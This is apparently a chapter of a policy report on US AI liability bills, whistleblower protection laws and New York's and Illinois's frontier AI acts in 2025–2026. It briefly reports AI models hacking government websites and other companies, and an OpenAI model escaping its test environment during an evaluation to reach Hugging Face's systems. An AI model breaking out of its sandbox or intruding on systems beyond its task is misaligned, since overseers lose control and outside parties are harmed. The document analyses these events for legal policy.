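On 30 September 2025, the day after Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a federal liability bill called the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. Hawley compared a harmful AI system to a defective toy car.

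The bill would make developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. A victim could point to a reasonable, safer design, and in some cases a court could infer a defect. A business that deployed an AI system would share liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

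The bill would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. It would not prescribe any development steps. Its findings mention teenagers who died after using chatbots, and its endorsers included groups concerned with children. Encode also endorsed the bill, so at least one of SB 53's sponsors still wanted liability after accepting SB 53 without it.

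Other proposals would have reduced developers' liability in return for publication. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would have made developers that published technical documentation about their models immune from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use AI to serve clients. The text on Congress.wiki makes exceptions for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and use outside professional work.

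Illinois considered a much broader liability shield in 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. It could also have met the publication conditions by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for a similar substitute in August 2025, and the journalist Cutinello described the Illinois bill as an OpenAI initiative.

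The bill defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Oddly, a developer would have faced ordinary negligence claims for carelessly causing $900 million in damage but would have been protected from them if the damage reached $1.1 billion. The Larkmoor attack cost $1.4 billion, so the port operators would have had to prove recklessness. They might have been able to, but only because the testers had written a memo.

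Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that companies' state of mind usually does not matter in highly dangerous activities, and that the bill set the bar "very low". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because the publication requirement was weak and the protection nearly total.

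Without a liability shield, fear of a bankrupting judgment could keep useful models off the market, and making immunity conditional on published safety plans gives companies a strong reason to publish them. But SB 3444 had no mechanism for enforcing the plans, so a company could have gained immunity with a poor one. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired passage saying that several policy experts thought the bill more extreme than anything OpenAI had backed before.

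The Illinois Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. Two months later the state enacted SB 315, which leaves existing remedies unchanged. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would have created product liability rules for developers much like those in the AI LEAD Act. SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

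Liability became more urgent in Congress after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other companies. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill covering hacking by AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable. Accounts of the liability standard differ. Before the senators introduced the bill, Roll Call reported that it would punish reckless design and deployment. Stanciuc says that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which would be easier to prove than recklessness.

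On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue when an AI agent harms them. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, whereas SB 1047's supporters had assured critics that their bill did not go that far. Trahan's draft would fill the gap that Hawthorne identified, but it would also make careful developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Its defenders can answer that developers are better able than third parties to insure against such accidents, at least until the insurance runs out.

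Senate negotiators have worked on a draft bill that would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). After winning both chambers in the November midterms, Democrats began preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability for the new Congress in January 2027, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

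## Whistleblower protection bills, 2024 to 2026

The laws and lawsuits described so far depend on facts that the developer holds. A state can fine a company for misleading the public about its tests only if officials learn the results, and a victim can sue over an ignored warning only if the warning becomes known. A company's staff usually learn these facts first, but in 2024 American law gave most of them little protection if they spoke up.

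### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute forbids employers from punishing employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. It applies to every industry, but it excludes contractors and doesn't protect people who warn that a legal activity is dangerous (Institute for Law & AI, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). Most states have a similar gap. Congress protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private workers have only separate federal laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A researcher who thought in 2024 that a new model could help someone build a weapon probably had no violation to report, because no American law required the developer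 to hold the model back.

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's safety research, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that departing employees had to either sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI or lose all their equity in the company. The agreement also forbade them to tell anyone they had signed it, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story, but the law had offered him little help.

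In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that their confidentiality agreements were too broad and kept them from speaking out. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity" (quoted by LawAI), while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. That year, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record of sponsoring whistleblower laws, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements.

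### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. Its other sponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Two California representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, sponsored the House version.

The text, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover staff at a small start-up, or at a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients. They could report any of the following:

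- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let somebody, including a foreign government, steal or otherwise obtain AI at or beyond the state of the art.

The worker needs only to reasonably believe that the report is true. The last item would protect an employee who warned that a leading model's weights were easy to copy, even if nobody had copied them and nobody would be hurt.

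The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or stop the problem, as well as testimony and help with official investigations. It would not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill's burden of proof comes from aviation law and, like SB 53's, falls mostly on the employer. A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

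No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into private arbitration first. A former OpenAI employee who had signed away the right to criticize the company could therefore still warn Congress. But the bill would not have protected the Right to Warn letter, because it was addressed to the public.

Summaries of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act tend to miss a weakness in its time limits. A worker would generally have six years to sue, or three from learning the relevant facts, but would first have to complain to the Department of Labor. For that complaint, the bill adopts the procedures of aviation law, which allows just 90 days, and sets no other deadline. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the minimum as three years. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a worker who relied on that figure might lose the right both to complain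 and to sue.

A bigger problem is that the bill protects someone who reports a substantial and specific danger only if they believe there was a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Supporters usually leave this condition out when they describe the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from two research groups, point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition. An employer could answer a claim by pointing to any response, however superficial.

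The condition that a report describe a failure to respond to a danger could matter most for an employee's first warning. In the invented case of Larkmoor, two testers sent their manager a memo in March warning that a model could break into corporate networks, and the company dismissed one of them in May. Larkmoor could argue that the memo reported no failure because the company had not yet had a chance to respond. A sympathetic court might reject that argument, but Larkmoor could not make it under SB 53, which requires a Californian employee to believe only that the danger exists.

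### Support from both parties

Both parties have reasons to support a bill of this kind. It creates no regulator and sets no standard for models, so a legislator who opposes AI regulation can still vote for it. The clause on stolen technology appeals to members worried about China, and whistleblowers' right to go straight to Congress gives members of both parties better information. Gitau and colleagues present protected disclosure as an alternative to burdensome risk-management rules.

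Congress has often written whistleblower protections for particular industries, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes. The National Law Review says that Congress passed recent ones unanimously or without controversy. More than thirty senators from both parties belong to a caucus on whistleblower protection, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*.

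In June 2025, 22 groups wrote in support of the bill, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. None of them is an AI developer. Five work mainly with whistleblowers or on fraud: the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Signals Network, the Anti-Fraud Coalition and Psst.org. Eight work on technology policy: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for Humane Technology, the Center for Youth and AI, Encode, Public Knowledge, the Secure AI Project and the Tech Oversight Project. The others are CoFund, Demand Progress, the Design It For Us Coalition, the National Consumers League, the National Decency Coalition, the National Employment Law Project, NoSo November, Working Partnerships USA and the Young People's Alliance.

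The groups addressed their letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who chairs the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The bill is before his committee rather than the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, and this is one likely reason for the delay. A popular bill can wait indefinitely if the responsible committee has other priorities, and few bills this narrow get Senate floor time by themselves.

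In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered them.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Its final contents were still open on 12 November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). If whistleblower protection is not in the final text, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors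 will have to introduce it again. That shouldn't be hard, since half the original Senate sponsors are Democrats and their party is about to take control of Congress.

The standalone proposal also competes with the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft that contains its own whistleblower protections. Including them may win votes for the larger package, but it exposes an uncontroversial proposal to every dispute over that package.

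### What SB 53 gives Californian employees

SB 53 already protects some of the same people. California's older statute covers reports of illegal conduct, so any employee of a frontier developer may report a violation of the act. An engineer who knows that the company's published test results are misleading, or that it has ignored its own frontier AI framework, can safely tell the state. LawAI calls this protection "a critical oversight mechanism".

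Only covered employees are protected when they warn about dangers that break no law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase probably includes most people whose work relates to safety. A court that reads it broadly might also include the security team, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a court that reads it narrowly might include only the few people who study catastrophic risk. Employees who aren't sure whether they are covered have to guess before speaking, and will often assume they aren't.

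The definition excludes contractors. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and company officers, but the legislature removed them between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the same rewrite that removed audits. Developers often hire contractors to evaluate models or attack them to find weaknesses, so the law leaves out some of the people best placed to notice a danger. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat the arrangement as employment, but that would require a lawsuit.

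Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them "in public or in private". Gandhi accepted that very broad protections might invite abuse. But the protected disclosures go to officials or managers, who are unlikely to pass a trade secret to a competitor, so fear of embarrassment explains the companies' position better than concern about trade secrets does.

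Two early supporters of the bill regretted the change. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network called the narrower scope "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted fairly broad and standard protections. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and a spokesperson declined to say who had taken part.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is endangering the public. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must stem from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. As LawAI notes, an employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet this standard. An employee who expected a model to kill hundreds of people in separate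 accidents might not meet it either.

Nobody can precisely calculate the toll of a disaster that has not happened. The reasonable-cause standard helps, because a court would ask whether the employee's estimate was sensible rather than require proof. Still, an employee deciding whether to risk a career by giving a warning would have to consider a number that has little to do with whether the warning is worth hearing.

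Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these dangers, or violations of the act, inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on their response and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These deadlines make it harder for a middle manager to quietly shelve a complaint.

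An employee who uses SB 53's anonymous reporting channel may still be identified. If only a dozen people at a company understand a particular test, managers can probably work out which of them complained, and SB 53 does not forbid them to try. Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. An honest employee with little evidence could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if dismissed.

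SB 53 is stricter than the federal bill, S. 1792, about contracts that silence employees. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure (statute text as reproduced by Counsel Stack). A company therefore violates SB 53 by imposing such a contract, whereas S. 1792 makes the contract unenforceable but does not forbid companies to write it. SB 53 could still allow a ban on criticizing the company in public, provided the ban left employees free to use the official channels.

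The older labor law lets the state fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. LawAI calls these fines "meagre", and SB 53's other fines can reach $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat, because it can bring damages, legal fees and a court order stopping the retaliation while the case continues.

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger that breaks no law to California's attorney general or to a "federal authority", which the act does not define. LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress, whom S. 1792 names. The attorney general also has no clear power to act on such a report unless the company has broken a law, so a fully protected employee's warning could lead to no action.

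### Two mistakes about SB 53

A San Francisco Public Press chart comparing SB 53 with other whistleblower laws states that SB 53 does not protect employees before harm occurs. The accompanying article makes an exception for employees who predict a catastrophe. LawAI reads the act as protecting warnings of catastrophic danger in general, and the statute supports that reading.

Neither ground for a report requires that anyone has been hurt. The first requires that the developer's activities "pose" a danger, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model "will" contribute to deaths or damage. The second is a violation of the act, which a company can commit without injuring anyone, for example by publishing a false account of its tests.

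The newspaper seems to have mistaken the list of critical safety incidents for a list of what employees may report. Most of those incidents involve harm that has already happened. But the list determines which employees are covered and which events the company must report, while the definition of catastrophic risk determines what employees may report. Wiener was therefore right to tell the newspaper that protection applies "before or after" harm.

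Rosenberg's complaint that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball is also too strong, since the employee does not have to prove the prediction. Her underlying point still holds, because SB 53 does not protect every warning about the risk of a critical safety incident. The law protects an employee who warns that a model might escape its developer's control and kill one person only if the company has also broken a law or a catastrophe is likely.

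The newspaper was also wrong to read SB 53 as preventing whistleblowers from recovering losses in the value of equity. SB 53 provides that such losses do not count as "damage to, or loss of, property", the phrase its definition of catastrophic risk uses to measure a disaster. A scandal is therefore not a catastrophe just because it wipes $1 billion off a company's market value. The exclusion does not limit what a dismissed employee can claim.

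The newspaper was nevertheless right that the law contains no provision on companies taking back equity, the threat that Saunders and Kokotajlo faced. A company that cancelled a covered employee's shares because of a protected report would almost certainly be retaliating, but it is less certain how much the employee could recover. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages, and courts often treat claims for lost equity as speculative.

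### How other laws compare

New York relies on its general labor law to protect whistleblowers instead of copying SB 53's whistleblower sections into the RAISE Act. The labor law is broader than those sections in most ways.

| Law or proposal | Who has protection | Legal but dangerous conduct they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees, and contractors and advisers working on these risks | An unreasonable risk of critical harm from a model of any size |
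| California working group's advice | Employees, contractors and third parties | Safety risks generally |
| SB 53 | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| S. 1792 (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse in security |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
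| Illinois's general law | Employees | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
| Federal rail law | Employees of railroads and their contractors | A hazardous safety or security condition |
| Federal aviation law | Employees of aviation companies and their contractors | None, since the report must concern a violation |

A safety researcher in OpenAI's New York office would therefore have wider protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco. The New York researcher could report a danger that threatened only one person, and would be protected whatever their job title. However, New York's law normally requires employees to raise the matter with their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger. Employees in California can go to the state first.

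Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act, effective January 2025, to protect reports of dangers as well as illegal acts. Staff at AI developers in Illinois therefore had this protection a year and a half before the state's frontier AI law.

Laws in New York, Illinois and California protected reports of unsafe but legal practices before SB 53, although Wiener said that, as far as he knew, it was the first to do so. California's health care law, for example, protects staff and patients who report unsafe care. The San Francisco Public Press was right to object to Wiener's claim, but it exaggerated when it wrote that the federal aviation law covers any safety hazard. That law protects reports of violations of safety rules. It works well enough because aviation has detailed rules on nearly everything, so most dangerous practices break one. Frontier AI has very few rules, so its whistleblowers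 need a law that covers dangers directly.

Wiener presented SB 53 as following the working group's advice. The group had concluded that protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees would bring "stronger accountability benefits", but the law Newsom signed followed that advice less closely than Wiener's July draft had.

### Cases in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected in the preceding weeks to a product launch she thought risky, and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this difficulty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

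SB 53 might not have helped her even if her account is correct. It was in force by then, and a senior safety executive may well be a covered employee, but a product that harms children one at a time does not pose a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. She would have had to show that she had reported something illegal. If she could, a dismissal within 90 days of her report would be presumed retaliatory under another California law, SB 497, unless OpenAI rebutted the presumption. S. 1792 would have fit her case better, since a danger to children's health can be substantial and specific without threatening 50 lives.

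OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raises the same problem for a security researcher. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown flaw. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and told the government. A covered employee could have relied on SB 53 if they had predicted $1 billion in damage, but probably not if they had predicted roughly what did happen, a break-in at another company.

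SB 53's whistleblower protections also apply only at frontier developers. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they have used. Employees at other labs might need confidential information about training runs to know whether the act covers them. The federal bill avoids this problem by covering AI employers of any size.

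### Proposals to improve the federal bill

OnLabor prefers S. 1792 to SB 53 because it protects more people and covers more kinds of danger, while still respecting companies' legitimate interests. Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to pass it, but with changes. Their simplest change is to delete "failure to appropriately respond", which would leave the "substantial and specific danger" standard that courts have interpreted for decades. I think this is their most valuable amendment, because it would widen protection with almost no downside and remove an argument that employers would otherwise try.

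Sayidali and colleagues would also have the bill state that the back pay a court must double includes equity. Anthropic's engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. If a court left the equity out, doubling a year's back pay would yield only about one year's normal pay, and the employee might also lose shares worth several years' salary. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence stating that taking back equity is a form of retaliation, which would address the threat to Kokotajlo more directly than any clause in the current bill.

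An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not know that a court would refuse to enforce it. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage reports even when they have no legal force. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI. California's SB 53 already includes a version of it, so a federal rule would extend that protection to more people.

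**Outside testers.** S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. If a developer lets an independent organization test a model without paying it, the organization's researchers would have no protection against the developer. They could lose access to the model for reporting, for example, that the developer had published only its favorable results. The proposed amendment would cover anyone who had access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Congress and the courts have already extended corporate fraud protections to the employees of subsidiaries and contractors, for much the same reason. Sayidali and colleagues accept that developers would need to remain free to cut off testers who broke the terms of access, and courts would sometimes struggle to distinguish this from retaliation.

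**Visas.** Many AI researchers live in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Losing the job can mean leaving the country, and winning in court two years later would be too late. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and letting the worker stay for up to two years, with renewals while the case continues. They would also let courts restore an employee's position during the case. The immigration clause could lose the bill some Republican votes, so the bill's backers might do better to propose the clause separately.

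The federal bill compensates the whistleblower but does not fine the company. The amendments would add a civil penalty for each violation of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five in cases that involved violence or a serious public danger. A penalty that a large company would notice may be justified. The Washington Post reported in December 2025 that Meta had used aggressive legal tactics against former employees who made allegations about the company, and those whistleblowers spent years without work. But companies have had little reason to fight the bill in public, and the prison terms would make them fight it hard.

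The riskiest proposal would protect people who go to the press if official channels have failed or are plainly futile, or if they reasonably believe that a serious danger is imminent. This would have covered something like the Right to Warn letter, and it addresses the concern that the attorney general may receive a warning but have no power to act on it. The draft excludes classified information, but a detailed account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would usually not be classified, and publishing it could help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A safer version would protect the warning but not technical details that nobody needs in order to understand it.

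Gitau and colleagues would also amend S. 1792 to cover reports of violations of state AI laws. The current draft covers only violations of federal law, but the duties to publish a framework and report incidents come from California, New York and Illinois. The amendment would do little if Congress overrode those states' laws. A coalition of whistleblower groups made a related argument against preemption in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). Without state safety standards, employees would have fewer violations to report, and the general whistleblower laws that protect reports of illegal acts would again offer little protection for reports about AI.

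## New York, Illinois and the return of audits, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was much stricter than SB 53 and closer to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with text modelled on SB 53. Illinois adopted the same approach in 2026 and added a yearly outside audit, which California had cut from SB 53. By autumn 2026, Newsom was also asking for outside checks.

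### The bill New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Senate version went to committee on 27 March 2025. The sponsors amended it on 3 and 9 June, and the legislature passed it on 12 June, according to Open States, a site that tracks state bills.

The New York State Senate's 3 June version of the bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one model. SB 53 bases its threshold on revenue, but the New York bill, like SB 1047, would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales. It exempted universities when they did academic research.

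New York's text also covered models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom had objected that a law aimed at the largest models would miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. New York's definition partly answered that objection, since a distilled model can be very capable without using 10^26 operations in its own training. SB 53 has no distillation clause.

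Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. The state could have requested a copy of the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer would also have had to install "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", and could not have deployed a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes committed by a model. "Deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance, so the ban would have applied even to a dangerous model the company never sold.

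The developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, or a model acting without a user's request would have counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

Under New York's bill, the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed larger penalties in most cases, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Its first penalty for Larkmoor, the invented developer that ignored its testers' warning, could have reached $40 million, but only after the attack on the ports. New York's attorney general could have sought $10 million as soon as Larkmoor released the model without adequate safeguards, or asked a court to stop the release.

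The last amendment narrowed the bill. The 3 June text counted a model's crimes if it acted with "limited human intervention". The passed version, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises it, required "no meaningful human intervention". Larkmoor's lawyers would have welcomed the change, because their best argument was that the gang had supervised the attack.

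Accounts disagree about whether the passed bill required outside audits. The 3 June text required them every year. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed audits among the passed bill's duties, and a California Assembly committee cited the bill as a precedent when it added audits to SB 53 that July. But Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), which summarises the passed version, describes an annual review by the developer itself. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the audit requirement as part of "earlier drafts".

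Most likely, the sponsors dropped the audit requirement on 9 June, before the vote, and the other accounts relied on the older version of the bill. If so, Hochul had no audit requirement to remove, and California's committee cited a rule that New York had already abandoned.

### Hochul's rewrite

The legislature did not send Hochul the bill until 9 December 2025, and opponents used the preceding six months to press for changes. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a ready-made alternative that the industry had already come to accept.

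Before the vote, a coalition warned legislative leaders in a letter that the bill would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers" and hurt innovation in New York and nationally (reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*). Gounardes later said the bill had succeeded despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

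Opponents also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In November, while Hochul was still deciding on the bill, the group named Bores as its first target. Bores, the bill's sponsor, was running for Congress in Manhattan, so the group could punish him in that race and warn legislators elsewhere. He still negotiated for a stronger law than Hochul had offered.

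MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless its whole text was replaced with California's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she treated her proposal as a best offer, but legislators could not accept so much weakening. They eventually won some improvements, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The complaint has some force, because a company could not have known in advance which safeguards a court would consider appropriate or how much risk was unreasonable. But the replacement is specific mainly about what companies must write down, and like SB 53 it sets no minimum standard for a framework.

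Lawmakers introduced the agreed changes in early January 2026. The Senate passed them 58–1 on 28 January and the Assembly followed on 11 March, according to the AI Law Wiki. Hochul signed them on 27 March, and the act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the act with the 2025 bill, mostly as it stood on 3 June.

| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk | Duty to follow the developer's own framework |
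| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk | Allowed, unless the framework rules it out |
| Test for the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smallest catastrophe, in casualties | 100 | 51 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
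| State access to the full safety plan | On request | No such right |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | In the 3 June text, probably not in the passed bill | None |
| Ownership disclosure and fees | None | Required of large developers |
| Supervision | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

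The 72-hour deadline is the clearest holdover from the original bill, but the narrower definition of an incident makes it less useful. Developers must report a death caused by a model to New York sooner than to California, and they don't have to report a near miss to either state.

The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the New York law "does not advance substantively further" than SB 53, which is nearly right about what companies must do. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording differs in one useful way. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. California's legislature had dropped similar words from SB 53, so a framework vague enough for California may not satisfy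 New York.

The New York law goes further on state supervision of companies because its new office can write rules. These could, for example, explain how much detail a framework needs, though a company might challenge a rule that seemed to restore the safety duty Hochul had removed.

In California, a large developer can change the quarterly schedule for its summaries on internal use by notifying the state, but in New York it needs the new office's approval. The office must also consider passing incident reports and these summaries to the attorney general, who can sue.

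From January 2027, a large frontier developer must have filed an ownership statement and paid its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and a public company must name any ultimate parent that owns at least half of it. Companies must renew the filing every two years and update it when ownership changes.

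This filing is the closest the New York law comes to a licence, but a company only has to submit information, not show that its models are safe. The office will also publish a list of the companies that file, which should help employees and journalists tell which developers these laws cover.

Under the final act, Larkmoor's fines for a misleading statement, a breach of its framework and a late report could have totalled $7 million, assuming that a court treated the last two as later violations. In California, they could have totalled $3 million.

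### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in late May 2026. The vote was 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Airia (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July by most accounts, though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

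OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, although they had disagreed that spring over SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from most liability for catastrophes. The trade association TechNet objected to the Illinois bill. It had also opposed California's SB 53 unless the state amended it further, even though leading AI companies were willing to accept that law.

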